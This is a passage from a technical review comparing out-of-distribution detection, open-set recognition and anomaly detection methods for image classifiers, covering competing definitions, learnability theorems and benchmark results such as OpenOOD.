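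The first score can rank inputs differently from the others. Suppose there are ten classes, input A has r = 0.9 and m = 0.5, and input B has r = 0.6 and m = 0.99. The first score is higher for A (0.9 versus 0.6), but the second is higher for B (0.59 versus 0.45), as is the third (0.63 versus 0.46).

The same kind of calculation applies to Deep SAD, whose loss at each point is a × d² + b/d². Here d is the distance from the network's output to a fixed centre, and a and b are proportional to the densities of normal and anomalous training inputs at that point. If the network is flexible enough to minimise this loss at every point, d² equals √(b/a), so the ideal score ranks inputs by the density ratio, as r does. In this respect Deep SAD is closer to a background class than to outlier exposure, with which Salehi and colleagues grouped it.

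Bitterwolf and colleagues then trained the methods on the same data, with the same kind of network and nearly always the same schedule. For CIFAR-10 they used a large collection of web photographs as outside data and seven other image sets as tests. The table gives the FPR95:

| Method | Ideal score | Average | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | m | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
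| Energy with outside data | r | 18.6% | 10.4% | 65.6% |
| Background class, its own output | r | 18.8% | 2.4% | 72.0% |
| Known-versus-outside detector | r | 19.6% | 4.7% | 77.5% |
| Background class, largest known class | r × m | 16.5% | 7.5% | 55.2% |
| The same detector combined with a classifier | r × m | 16.0% | 8.6% | 58.8% |
| Outlier exposure | r × (m − 1/K) + 1/K | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% |

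All six methods that use outside data had similar average rates across five combinations of known and outside data. Most averaged between 18% and 20%, compared with 61% for an ordinary classifier, and none was consistently best.

The methods differ in the last column, where the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10. Every method that used the score r alone did worse than the ordinary classifier, and every method that also used m did somewhat better. The averages hide this difference because all six methods rejected nearly all the noise and indoor scenes. If the unknown inputs resemble the known ones more than they resemble the outside data, r provides little information for telling known from unknown.

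The equivalences hold for ideal networks with unlimited data, but may not hold in real training. The detector in the table shared its features with a classifier. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the two as separate networks and combined their outputs with the same formula, the average rate rose from 16% to 21% on CIFAR-10 and from 33% to 42% on CIFAR-100. How well a network estimates r and m can matter more than how a method combines them.

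### When a second discovery is useful

The pairs can now be sorted by how similar they are and whether the later researchers cited the earlier ones:

| Earlier | Later | Relation | Cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss, OOD (2017) | Entropic open-set loss, OSR (2018) | identical | no |
| Confidence loss, OOD (2017) | Outlier exposure, OOD (2018) | identical | yes |
| Entropic open-set loss, OSR (2018) | Outlier exposure, OOD (2018) | identical | no |
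| Maximum logit, OOD (2019) | Maximum logit, OSR (2021) | identical | no |
| MSP, OOD (2016) | Softmax response, selective classification (2017) | identical | both repeat Chow (1957) |
| Energy score, OOD (2020) | Maximum logit, OSR (2021) | near variant | yes |
| Nearest neighbours, AD (2020) | Nearest neighbours, OOD (2022) | near variant | yes |
| Outlier exposure, OOD (2018) | Deep SAD, AD (2019) | shared idea | yes, in a list |

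All three pairs marked "no" match a paper on OOD detection with one on open-set recognition. We can't tell from eight pairs, picked because someone suspected duplication, how common it was. But they do suggest that the charge of neglect is fairer between these two fields than between either of them and anomaly detection. The papers in one of the three pairs appeared only a month apart, which looks more like simultaneous work than neglect.

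One defence of separate fields is that a result is more trustworthy when two groups reach it independently. This holds if the second group did not build on the first, used different data, and could have got a different answer. The maximum logit meets these conditions reasonably well. Two groups with different explanations and different kinds of test found that it beat the MSP, and the second group's six-class result exposed a gap in the first group's explanation. The finding that varied outside examples work better is also better supported because it appeared with two different losses, although Ruff and colleagues knew of outlier exposure.

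Agreement between two groups is much weaker evidence when both use the same test sets, because a flaw in those sets can mislead both. Publication bias also matters, since a group that tried the maximum logit and saw no improvement would probably not have written a paper about it.

The entropic open-set loss and outlier exposure are the same method, but a reader who takes them for different ones will not compare their results on house numbers, and so will miss the sign that the outside images matter more than the loss. Dhamija and colleagues also extended their loss with a term that shrinks the features of outside images and lengthens those of known ones. A version of this extension did better than the basic loss on CIFAR-10, with similar images from CIFAR-100 as the unknowns. Hendrycks and colleagues, who used the same basic loss and a much more varied set of outside images, did not test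 the extension.

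## Surveys propose common definitions, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tried to give these fields a common vocabulary. Three of them put everything under a single name, and each chose one already used in its members' earlier work or by their funder. Ruff, who had worked on Deep SAD, and several colleagues chose "anomaly". Boult and Scheirer, the founders of open-set recognition, chose "novelty", the word used by the military programme that funded the work. Yixuan Li, a co-author of ODIN, co-wrote a survey that chose "out-of-distribution". Li also co-wrote a survey that kept the old names and sorted the methods instead. Li's two surveys both came out in October 2021, but they define anomaly detection differently.

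### Anomalies as low-density inputs

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, start from a distribution P⁺ that describes normal behaviour in some task. If p⁺ is its density, the anomalies are the set

A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ},

where τ is low enough that normal data seldom fall in A. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a τ of 0.058 makes every value beyond ±1.96 an anomaly, including the 5% of normal values that land there. This is Bishop's density threshold turned into a definition.

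Some authors distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties, and Ruff and colleagues explain the distinction with cats. If P⁺ is the distribution of cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is an improbable draw from P⁺. A new breed is a novelty because P⁺ has changed to include it. Users may want to study the anomaly, delete the outlier and update the model for the novelty. But the methods for finding all three are essentially the same, so Ruff and colleagues call them all anomalies.

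The surveys separate anomalies by what makes them unusual. A price of $1 for an Apple share was normal before 1997 but would have been an anomaly in 2021, so the relevant density, p⁺(x | t), depends on the date t. A group of inputs can be anomalous together even if each is normal alone. A cut in a carpet is a "sensory" anomaly, while a dog among cats is a "semantic" one. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison, a white cat can be closer to a white dog than to other cats.

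Under this definition, a blank image can count as normal even if almost no normal images are blank. This is a known weakness of density thresholds.

### Novelty in the world, in observations and in the agent

The work on "novelty" grew out of SAIL-ON, a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as a situation that violates a system's assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. DARPA acknowledged that open-set methods could find new classes with reasonable accuracy, but objected that they worked only on well-defined tasks, such as noticing letters among digits, and did not cover changes in the environment, the context or the goals. One explicit aim of the programme was an "accurate and accepted theory of novelty".

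DARPA's SAIL-ON programme began in November 2019, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), which describes a project that used Monopoly with altered rules. Some teams wrote software that generated novelties, and others built systems to cope with them. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) lists the programme's eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. A new class of photograph belongs under objects or agents. DARPA had warned in its call that the order of the levels might be wrong, and by 2023 they were no longer ranked. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) explains that the word "hierarchy" remains only for historical reasons.

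Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, approached the theory from a different side. Their framework separates the state of the world, what an agent's sensors report about it, and the agent's internal state. It also keeps a record E of every world state encountered so far. A new world state w′ is then:

- a world novelty if it is unlike everything in the record, which means that the smallest dissimilarity D(w, w′) to any w in E exceeds a threshold δ;
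- an observation novelty if the same holds for a dissimilarity computed from what the sensors report, with its own threshold; and
- an agent novelty if the agent flags it or cannot match it to any state it knows.

Combinations of the three have names, several of which describe a detector's successes and failures. When an unknown object looks new, the novelty is "unanimous" if the detector flags it and "ignored" if the detector misses it. A false alarm is a "faux" novelty. An "imperceptible" novelty is a change in the world that doesn't show up in the observations.

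The framework also measures regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. Boult and colleagues tried the framework on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but not gravity or the pole's length. A near-optimal agent that assumed the wrong gravity or pole length balanced the pole just as well over a reasonable range of values, but an unexpected sideways force on the cart made the agent fail, more often as the force grew.

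The framework of Boult and colleagues separates strange inputs from harmful ones, which a density threshold cannot do, but a detector usually can't compute the quantities it requires. They say that in general only an oracle with access to the full record can tell whether a world state is truly novel. They also let the user choose the dissimilarity measure and threshold, and note that each choice gives a different theory of novelty. Two groups could therefore both adopt the framework and still disagree about every input.

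Boult and colleagues argue that any theory that generates novelties from a fixed set of changes must be incomplete, because the possible results form a closed world. This argument is slightly at odds with the approach of SAIL-ON, the programme that funded their work, which tested its systems with novelty generators. A system can do well on these tests and still fail on a kind of change that no generator produces.

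### Four divisions under "generalized OOD detection"

Yang and colleagues gave the clearest map of the five tasks. They treat all of them as cases of "generalized OOD detection" and tell them apart with four questions:

1. Should the detector look for covariate shift or semantic shift?
2. Do the known data contain one class or several?
3. Must the system also classify the known inputs?
4. Does the system train first and meet new inputs later (an "inductive" task), or does it receive all the data at once (a "transductive" task)?

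Anomaly detection and novelty detection each split in two under this scheme, and the halves overlap:

| Task | Shift to detect | Known classes | Classify known inputs? | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | covariate | treated as one | no | train, then test |
| Semantic anomaly detection, or one-class novelty detection | semantic | one | no | train, then test |
| Multi-class novelty detection | semantic | several | no | train, then test |
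| Open-set recognition | semantic | several | yes | train, then test |
| OOD detection | usually semantic | usually several | yes, except in density-based methods | train, then test |
| Outlier detection | either | whatever the majority is | no | all at once |

Open-set recognition and OOD detection have nearly identical rows. Yang and colleagues say they are the same problem for classifiers and list three remaining differences: the test sets differ, OOD detection covers a wider range of tasks, and open-set researchers are reluctant to train on outside data. The third difference is weaker than it sounds, because Dhamija, Günther and Boult trained on outside images in 2018, and Yang and colleagues file that paper under OOD detection, next to outlier exposure.

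Outlier detection fits the framework least well because it is the only task without a separate training stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but include it partly because the names had long confused people. They leave out contextual and group anomalies, so the table does not cover the Apple share price example.

The formal definition of semantic shift is also incomplete without the surrounding text. Yang and colleagues write it as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), where P is the training distribution and P′ the new one. That condition holds even if dogs just become more common and cats rarer, which the older literature calls prior probability shift and which leaves a detector nothing to flag. They rule out this case by requiring, in words, that the unknown inputs share no labels with the training data.

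Yang and colleagues also define OOD detection as finding inputs that a model cannot generalise to, or that its designers don't want it to generalise to. This definition is more useful to an engineer, but comparing two datasets is no longer enough to decide what counts as out of distribution.

### Sorting by method and supervision

Salehi and colleagues focused less on distinguishing the tasks than on finding ideas that could transfer between them. They grouped detection methods by level of supervision and by whether the method was discriminative or generative. A discriminative method learns to tell categories apart, while a generative one models the data, for example by learning to reconstruct them.

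One of their examples is a problem in one-class learning. A network trained only to map normal images close to a fixed point can succeed by mapping every image there, normal or not. They report that Deep SVDD, the method that Deep SAD extends, does this if trained for long enough. One remedy is to transform each image in one of several known ways and train the network to recognise which transformation was used. The network then has to learn something about the images, and it tends to recognise the transformation less reliably when an image is unfamiliar. Novelty detection researchers developed this remedy because they had no class labels. Salehi and colleagues point out that open-set and OOD methods can add it to an ordinary classifier.

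In their definitions, novelty detection is the extreme case of open-set recognition, with a single known class. Both tasks assume clean training data, while anomaly detection does not.

### Where the definitions conflict

A fourth survey makes the disagreement easier to see. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, divide the terms with horses. A zebra is an anomaly, a Falabella (a very small breed of horse) is an outlier, and a new breed of horse is a novelty. They credit this terminology to Ruff and colleagues, who had described it and then decided not to use it. Here is how the definitions apply to a detector that has trained on photographs of horses:

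| Input | Ruff and colleagues | Hojjati and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Salehi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | anomaly | anomaly | novelty, or semantic anomaly | novelty if the training photographs are clean, anomaly if they may not be |
| Falabella | anomaly, if rare enough | outlier | normal | normal |
| New breed of horse | anomaly, if its density is low | novelty | normal | normal |

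The two "normal" entries for Yang and colleagues follow from their example of a hot-dog detector, which should accept both French and American hot dogs. Those for Salehi and colleagues follow from their requirement that normal data share a common meaning. Under the framework of Boult and colleagues, a Falabella would stop being novel once the system had encountered one, however rare the breed.

In the rows for the horse breeds, the groups disagree about what to flag. A detector that reports every rare breed is correct under one definition and raises false alarms under another. All four groups want the detector to flag the zebra and differ only in what they call that alarm.

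Salehi and colleagues' scheme gives the zebra two names, depending on whether the training data are clean. The distinction still matters because contamination makes detectors worse. Yang and colleagues leave it out of their four divisions and mention it only in a remark that some authors allow abnormal training examples in anomaly detection but not in novelty detection. Under their main definition, a method that needs clean data and one that tolerates contamination can therefore count as solutions to the same task. A fifth division, based on whether the training data may contain unknowns, would separate them.

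### Later use

None of the schemes became standard. *G-OSR* (2025), a benchmark for graph data, defined open-set recognition and OOD detection in wording close to that of Yang and colleagues. It defined anomaly detection differently, as searching a given graph for the parts with the highest anomaly scores. That looks more like outlier detection in Yang and colleagues' table.

*TAD-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for finding anomalous texts, separates anomaly detection from novelty detection in the same way as Salehi and colleagues. It allows anomalies in the training data and notes that several earlier benchmarks for "anomaly detection" in text are closer to novelty detection because they train only on normal examples. It cites the 2014 review of novelty detection for this distinction, which therefore existed well before the 2021 surveys.

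Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2024) wrote that open-set recognition and related fields lacked a unified reference work. They proposed the title of their survey, *Managing the unknown in machine learning* (MUML), as a new name for the whole area. They also included continual learning and active learning, which the 2021 surveys had mostly left out. Yang and colleagues' framework needed a revision in 2024 to cover models that learn from images and text together.

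Some people who build agents have used the SAIL-ON levels. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tasks, adopted them. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), by Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, used the programme's ontology to sort possible military surprises. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists the programme as complete. Its goal of an "accepted" theory of novelty does not seem to have been met, judging by the number of rival definitions still in use.

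### What a detector can learn from known data alone

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), by Fang and colleagues, again including Yixuan Li, took its problem statement from the definitions in Yang and colleagues' survey. Its theorems therefore apply to open-set recognition when there are several known classes and to one-class novelty detection when there is only one.

The learning algorithm receives n labelled examples of the known classes and none of the unknown ones. It produces a rule that classifies or rejects each input. If a share α of the inputs in use is unknown, the expected loss of the rule, called its risk, is

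R(α) = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in is the average loss on known inputs and R_out the average loss on unknown ones. The problem is learnable if some algorithm comes as close as one likes to the best rule available as n grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

The algorithm never sees the unknown inputs, so its rule cannot depend on them or on α. For a fixed rule, the formula above is a straight line in α. The lowest achievable risk may not be, because the best rule can change as unknown inputs become more common. Fang and colleagues prove that the problem is learnable only if the lowest achievable risk is also a straight line:

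min R(α) = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out.

(Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, since no single rule may reach it.)

Suppose that known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unknown ones evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, and that each mistake costs 1. Between 0.5 and 1 the two kinds are equally dense, so the best rule accepts inputs in this range if most inputs are known and rejects them if most are unknown. The lowest risk is therefore half of α or half of 1 − α, whichever is smaller, and it peaks at 0.25. The condition fails because its right-hand side is always zero, since accepting everything makes no mistakes on known inputs and rejecting everything makes none on unknown ones. When α is 0.9, a detector that always accepts inputs in the shared range is wrong about 45% of inputs, while the best rule is wrong about 5%. The detector could not learn to reject them from more examples of known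 inputs. Fang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a detector based on the energy score on overlapping data, with up to 25,000 examples.

No algorithm can therefore succeed on every possible pair of known and unknown distributions unless the available rules all accept and reject the same inputs.

The condition can also fail when known and unknown inputs never overlap. Suppose that the known inputs lie between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3, that the unknown ones lie between 1 and 2, and that each available rule accepts a single interval. No such rule accepts all the known inputs and rejects all the unknown ones. Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable. But OOD detection is not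 learnable, even without overlap, if the family has a finite VC dimension and its rules can accept infinitely many inputs. The proof also assumes that for every input, at least one rule in the family rejects it, which is true of most families in use.

Fang and colleagues also prove positive results. For neural networks that use the MSP, ODIN's temperature or the energy score, they show that the problem without overlap is learnable with a large enough network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They present this as theoretical support for those scores, but the support is weak. Digital images meet the condition, since a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, a number with about 7,400 digits. With one known class, a detector that accepts only exact copies of its training images would also count as a successful learner, because after enough examples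 it would have seen every normal image, although nobody could collect that many.

Fang and colleagues have a more useful result for what they call far-OOD detection, where unknown inputs keep some minimum distance from all known ones. If the inputs are also confined to a bounded region and the known classes are themselves learnable, detection is learnable, and a nearest-neighbour detector like that of Sun, Ming and colleagues will work. In near-OOD detection, such as telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, known and unknown inputs may overlap, so detection may not be learnable. Both tasks are called OOD detection and share a row in Yang and colleagues' table, but a guarantee for one does not imply a guarantee for the other. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal algorithm.

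Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, which does not depend on α. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory to AUROC and again found that no algorithm works for all distributions. To see why, suppose half the known inputs are a and half are b, and the unknown inputs are either all a or all b. The training data are the same in both cases. Ranking b as more familiar gives an AUROC of 0.75 if the unknown inputs are a and 0.25 if they are b, and ranking a as more familiar reverses these scores. Any detector's two AUROCs add up to 1, so none can reach 0.75 in both cases, although 0.75 is achievable in each.

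These theorems concern guarantees that hold at one rate for all the distributions under consideration. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought this standard too pessimistic for a technique that works reasonably well in practice. They also studied non-uniform learnability, in which, roughly, the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. They found that several of the negative results then became positive, and they gave an algorithm for every learnable case, with an estimate of how much data it needs.

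## Tests across the open-set and out-of-distribution divide, 2018 to 2026

The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues treats open-set recognition and OOD detection as the same problem for classifiers. If that is right, a method that does well on one community's tests should usually do well on the other's. Several groups began testing this around 2021.

### Accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones

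In a 2021 paper, Vaze and colleagues proposed using the maximum logit for open-set recognition. They also found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. With careful training, an ordinary classifier could perform about as well as methods designed for open sets, so some of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may have come from better classifier training.

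They also built a harder set of tests, the Semantic Shift Benchmark. For ImageNet, the known classes are the usual thousand and the unknown ones come from a larger version of the dataset. They also split a set of 200 bird species into known and unknown. They then sorted the unknown species into "easy" and "hard" by how many visual attributes they share with the known ones, a distinction the older measure of openness does not make.

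More accurate classifiers are not always better at rejecting unknown inputs. Zhang and colleagues expected two transformer networks with about 81% accuracy on ImageNet to detect unknown images better than an older convolutional network with 76%. They found no clear advantage, and the two scoring methods that worked best on the convolutional network did much worse on the transformers. They suspect that researchers had tailored these methods to convolutional networks. Wang, Vaze and Han found in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) that more accurate classifiers were better at OOD detection on small datasets but worse on large ones.

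Accuracy and rejection come apart most clearly when a network keeps learning after its release. Test-time adaptation updates a network on the unlabelled inputs it receives, to help it cope with covariate shift such as blur or noise. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, gave such networks batches that were half corrupted CIFAR-10 images and half corrupted house numbers:

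| Adaptation method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 0.779 |
| Tent | 85.3% | 0.700 |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 0.681 |
| UniEnt+ | 84.5% | 0.874 |
| Tent with separate class probabilities | 85.1% | 0.830 |

SoTTA has the best accuracy and the worst detection. Tent adjusts the network to be more confident about all inputs, presumably including the house numbers. UniEnt+ first estimates which inputs are unknown, then makes the network less confident about those. The method in the last row replaces softmax with a separate probability for each class so that all of them can be low at once, a property Jain and colleagues had wanted in 2014. This change lowers Tent's accuracy by 0.2 points and raises its AUROC by 0.13.

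This doesn't refute Vaze and colleagues, who compared ways of training a classifier before use. But an engineer can't assume that every change that raises accuracy will also help with unknown inputs.

### OpenOOD puts the methods side by side

The first broad comparison was OpenOOD, which Yang and colleagues released in 2022. They ran 35 methods from anomaly detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and work on model uncertainty on nine tests, one from anomaly detection, four from open-set recognition and four from OOD detection. They split the unknown images in each OOD test into near-OOD sets, which resemble the known images in style, and far-OOD sets, which differ in style too.

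Here are the average AUROCs for some of the methods:

| Method | Original field | Factory defects | Open-set tests | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | AD | 0.908 | 0.509 | 0.549 | 0.543 |
| DRÆM | AD | 0.970 | 0.672 | 0.765 | 0.893 |
| OpenMax | OSR | n/a | 0.806 | 0.798 | 0.833 |
| MSP | OOD | n/a | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis distance | OOD | n/a | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.877 |
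| Maximum logit | OOD and OSR | n/a | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.897 |
| Nearest neighbours | AD and OOD | n/a | 0.855 | 0.869 | 0.924 |

(The OOD averages of the two anomaly detectors leave out ImageNet, on which they were too slow to finish.)

Thirteen of the methods are scores applied to an already trained classifier. Across those thirteen, the published averages for open-set tests correlate at 0.86 with those for near-OOD tests, but at only 0.45 with those for far-OOD tests. The more important division is therefore within OOD detection, between near-OOD tests, which belong with open-set tests, and far-OOD tests, which measure something partly different.

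The Mahalanobis distance did much better on an out-of-distribution test than on an open-set one. With six known and four unknown CIFAR-10 classes, its AUROC was 0.429, worse than guessing. With all ten classes known and far-OOD images as the unknowns, its AUROC was 0.888, so someone who read only papers with far-OOD tests would have thought it a strong method.

The anomaly detectors' results also did not always carry over to other tests. Deep SVDD was good at finding scratches and dents on factory products but was close to chance on everything else. DRÆM, which compares an image with a reconstruction of it, transferred to far-OOD images but less well to the open-set tests. Both methods ignore class labels, which puts them at a disadvantage when there are several known classes. Classifier-based methods could not be tested on the factory images, because these show one type of product at a time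 and have no class labels.

Yang and colleagues ran each method only once. Their conclusion that extra outside data "seems not necessary" did not last. They based it on outlier exposure's AUROC of only 0.764 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, well below the 0.869 of the plain MSP. The outside data were the whole TinyImageNet training set, some of which was in distribution. For CIFAR-100, training on it cut the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 51%, a sign that something had gone wrong.

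In version 1.5 of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues admitted that the outside training classes had overlapped with the unknown test classes. They replaced the outside classes with 597 ImageNet classes that overlap with neither the known nor the test classes. Outlier exposure, which had scored below the baseline in the earlier version, now had the best result on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, at 0.948 against 0.880 for the MSP. The groups had also changed the training details, but the change in outside data is the most likely cause.

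Even this success was partly due to the 597 classes looking like TinyImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. For CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had the best near-OOD result, but on far-OOD images, which look nothing like TinyImageNet, it fell behind several methods that used no outside data.

### Outlier exposure on small and large tests

Wang and colleagues studied the same two fields more closely, with fewer methods. For the small OOD tests, they trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and took unknown images from six other datasets. For the small open-set tests, they used four splits, including the familiar division of CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes. Two others combined four known CIFAR-10 classes with 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, and the last divided the classes of TinyImageNet.

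They combined several scores with three kinds of training: ordinary training, outlier exposure, and ARPL+CS, an open-set method that learns points far from every known class. They then repeated the comparison on ImageNet and on collections of birds, cars and aircraft, using the Semantic Shift Benchmark for unknown classes and altered ImageNet pictures for covariate shift. These are the average AUROCs with the maximum logit as the score:

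| Training | Small OOD tests | Small open-set tests | Large tests, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.827 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.951 | 0.923 | 0.803 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.986 | 0.936 | 0.789 or 0.715 |

On the small tests, the three kinds of training rank in the same order in both columns. The open-set method helps on OOD tests and the OOD method helps on open-set tests, which is good evidence that the two communities could have been using each other's work all along. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two kinds of test. They found the maximum logit and the energy score, which both depend on the length of the feature vector, to be the most reliable scores on both.

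The correlation is looser than it sounds, though. Outlier exposure improved results on the three open-set tests with CIFAR images, but on TinyImageNet the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.813 to 0.802. Mixup, a technique that trains a network on blends of two images, left the open-set average almost unchanged at 0.907 but cut the OOD average to 0.866, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose a little. The worst disagreement involved an OOD score called SEM, which after outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 0.972 on the OOD tests and 0.326 on the open-set tests where it could be run. A paper that reported only one of these averages would have made SEM look either excellent or systematically wrong.

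The large tests reversed the result for outlier exposure. Its overall AUROC was 0.789 when the outside data were photographs of places and 0.715 when they were YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs. Ordinary training did better than either, at 0.827. (The individual results in the paper average 0.791 and 0.740 for the two kinds of outside data, not 0.789 and 0.715, but the order is the same.)

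The damage varied between datasets. With photographs of places as outside data, detection of unknown ImageNet classes improved slightly, from 0.803 to 0.824 on the easy set, but detection of unknown bird species fell from 0.883 to 0.792. With web photographs, detection of unknown aircraft fell from 0.907 to 0.742.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how close the outside images are to the unknown test images. They measured the distance in feature space from each unknown test image to its nearest neighbours among the outside images. Outlier exposure worked better when the average distance was smaller, and a second measure of distance gave the same pattern. The small tests used 300,000 random photographs as outside data, and these usually included the nearest neighbours of the unknown test images. The outside data in the large tests did not reliably include them.

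A correlation over a few datasets could have other causes, but they also ran a test that was closer to an experiment. They repeated the small tests with YFCC15M, which is about fifty times as large, in place of the 300,000 photographs. Performance was no better than with the original photographs, so adding more outside data does not help if it is the wrong data.

This fits the density ratio that Bitterwolf and colleagues derived in 2022 for detectors trained on outside data. An unfamiliar bird is rare among both the known and the outside images, so its ratio depends on two tiny densities that can hardly be estimated from the training data. If the outside data are photographs of places, the bird may well look more like the known birds than like the places.

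For a classifier with ten classes, a large random collection of images contains something similar to most test images. For a thousand classes, or for two hundred species of bird, the unknown classes that matter are narrow, and someone has to know what they are to collect them. Zhang and colleagues left outlier exposure out of their ImageNet test for nearly this reason, because they could not easily find outside images that didn't overlap with the test sets. Early open-set researchers were wrong that outside data wouldn't help on small tests, but this difficulty gives some support to their distrust of it for the open world.

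### Which shift should a detector flag?

Wang and colleagues agree with the 2021 survey that the methods are interchangeable, but disagree about which kind of shift each field is meant to address. They assign semantic shift to open-set recognition and covariate shift to OOD detection. The survey assigned semantic shift to both fields and left covariate shift mainly to a branch of anomaly detection.

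They argue that open-set tests are clearly about detecting new classes, but nobody had specified what kind of change OOD tests were meant to capture. They propose that OOD detection target covariate shift, which is useful to detect and which open-set recognition doesn't cover. In their example, a car's vision system is trained in daylight. At night it meets the same kinds of object but will probably make more mistakes, so a warning would be useful.

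The definitions in the paper don't quite match this proposal. The first describes semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. An image of an apple given to an animal classifier changes P(X), so it would not count as semantic shift. A second definition, which works better, divides an image's attributes into those that determine its class, such as the shape of a beak, and those that can vary freely, such as the background.

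The disagreement changes how detectors are scored. One of the large tests uses ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of known ImageNet objects. Wang and colleagues count a detector as correct when it flags a painting of a dog, and ordinary training with the maximum logit achieves an AUROC of 0.867. In the "full-spectrum" tests of Zhang and colleagues, the same painting counts as known, so flagging it is a false alarm. A detector unaffected by style would do no better than chance on the first test but would not be penalized on the second.

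Zhang and colleagues say the first kind of marking is a mistake, because a system that abstains on every flagged input throws away many correct answers. In their ImageNet near-OOD test, the altered images lowered most detectors' AUROC by more than 0.1. MOS, a method that first sorts the classes into broader groups, dropped the least, from 0.729 to 0.662.

It seems to me a mistake to settle this by deciding what "out-of-distribution" means.

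The car's owner cares whether the system still names objects correctly at night. Wang and colleagues partly address this with a measure they call outlier-aware accuracy. It counts an input as handled correctly if the system accepts it and labels it correctly, or rejects it when the label would have been wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, this accuracy is slightly higher for the MSP than for the maximum logit on an ordinary classifier (0.661 against 0.658), although the maximum logit has the higher AUROC on the large tests.

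### Rankings that depend on the dataset

Separate test conventions also made it easy to miss how unstable the rankings were within OOD detection. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little had proposed a stricter test in 2018, in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. It scores a detector on a source of unknown images that played no part in fitting it. In 2021 Tajwar and colleagues compared the MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and found that no method led on all the pairs of datasets. The title of their paper begins *No True State-of-the-Art?*

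That comparison covered only three methods and three small datasets, but Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with nearly 40 methods. Among scores for an already trained network, nearest neighbours had the highest AUROC on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, at 0.906. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.711, below the 0.760 for MSP. ASH, which removes most of a network's late activations before computing a score, had an AUROC of only 0.753 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but came first on ImageNet, with 0.782 for near-OOD and 0.957 for far-OOD images.

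With results like these, a researcher could make any of many methods look best by choosing the test sets. Zhang and colleagues criticise papers whose methods, like ODIN, were tuned on the unknown test data, but they don't accuse anyone of choosing test sets to favour a method.

Some of the test sets were also too easy because their images contained visible artefacts. The ODIN tests used large photographs shrunk to 32 pixels square to fit a network for CIFAR-10, and a detector can reject such images by detecting the artefacts this left. Zhang and colleagues excluded two of these sets, but Wang and colleagues included one of the two, made from the LSUN collection of scenes, among the six in their small OOD tests. Open-set tests don't have this problem because the known and unknown images come from one dataset and go through the same processing.

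### Known objects among the unknown, and the reverse

A test set of unknown images should not contain known objects. This is fairly quick to check for CIFAR-10 but harder for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, including many breeds of dog. A photograph taken to illustrate a texture or a landscape may also contain an object from one of those classes.

Suppose that a share c of the "unknown" images actually show known objects, and that a detector is perfect. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the detector will also accept about 95% of these contaminated images, so its FPR95 is about 0.95c instead of zero. Its AUROC is 1 − c/2, because it ranks a contaminated image above a known image half the time. If c is 20%, the detector gets an FPR95 of 19% and an AUROC of 0.9. A worse detector that wrongly rejects the known objects in the contaminated images would get a better FPR95.

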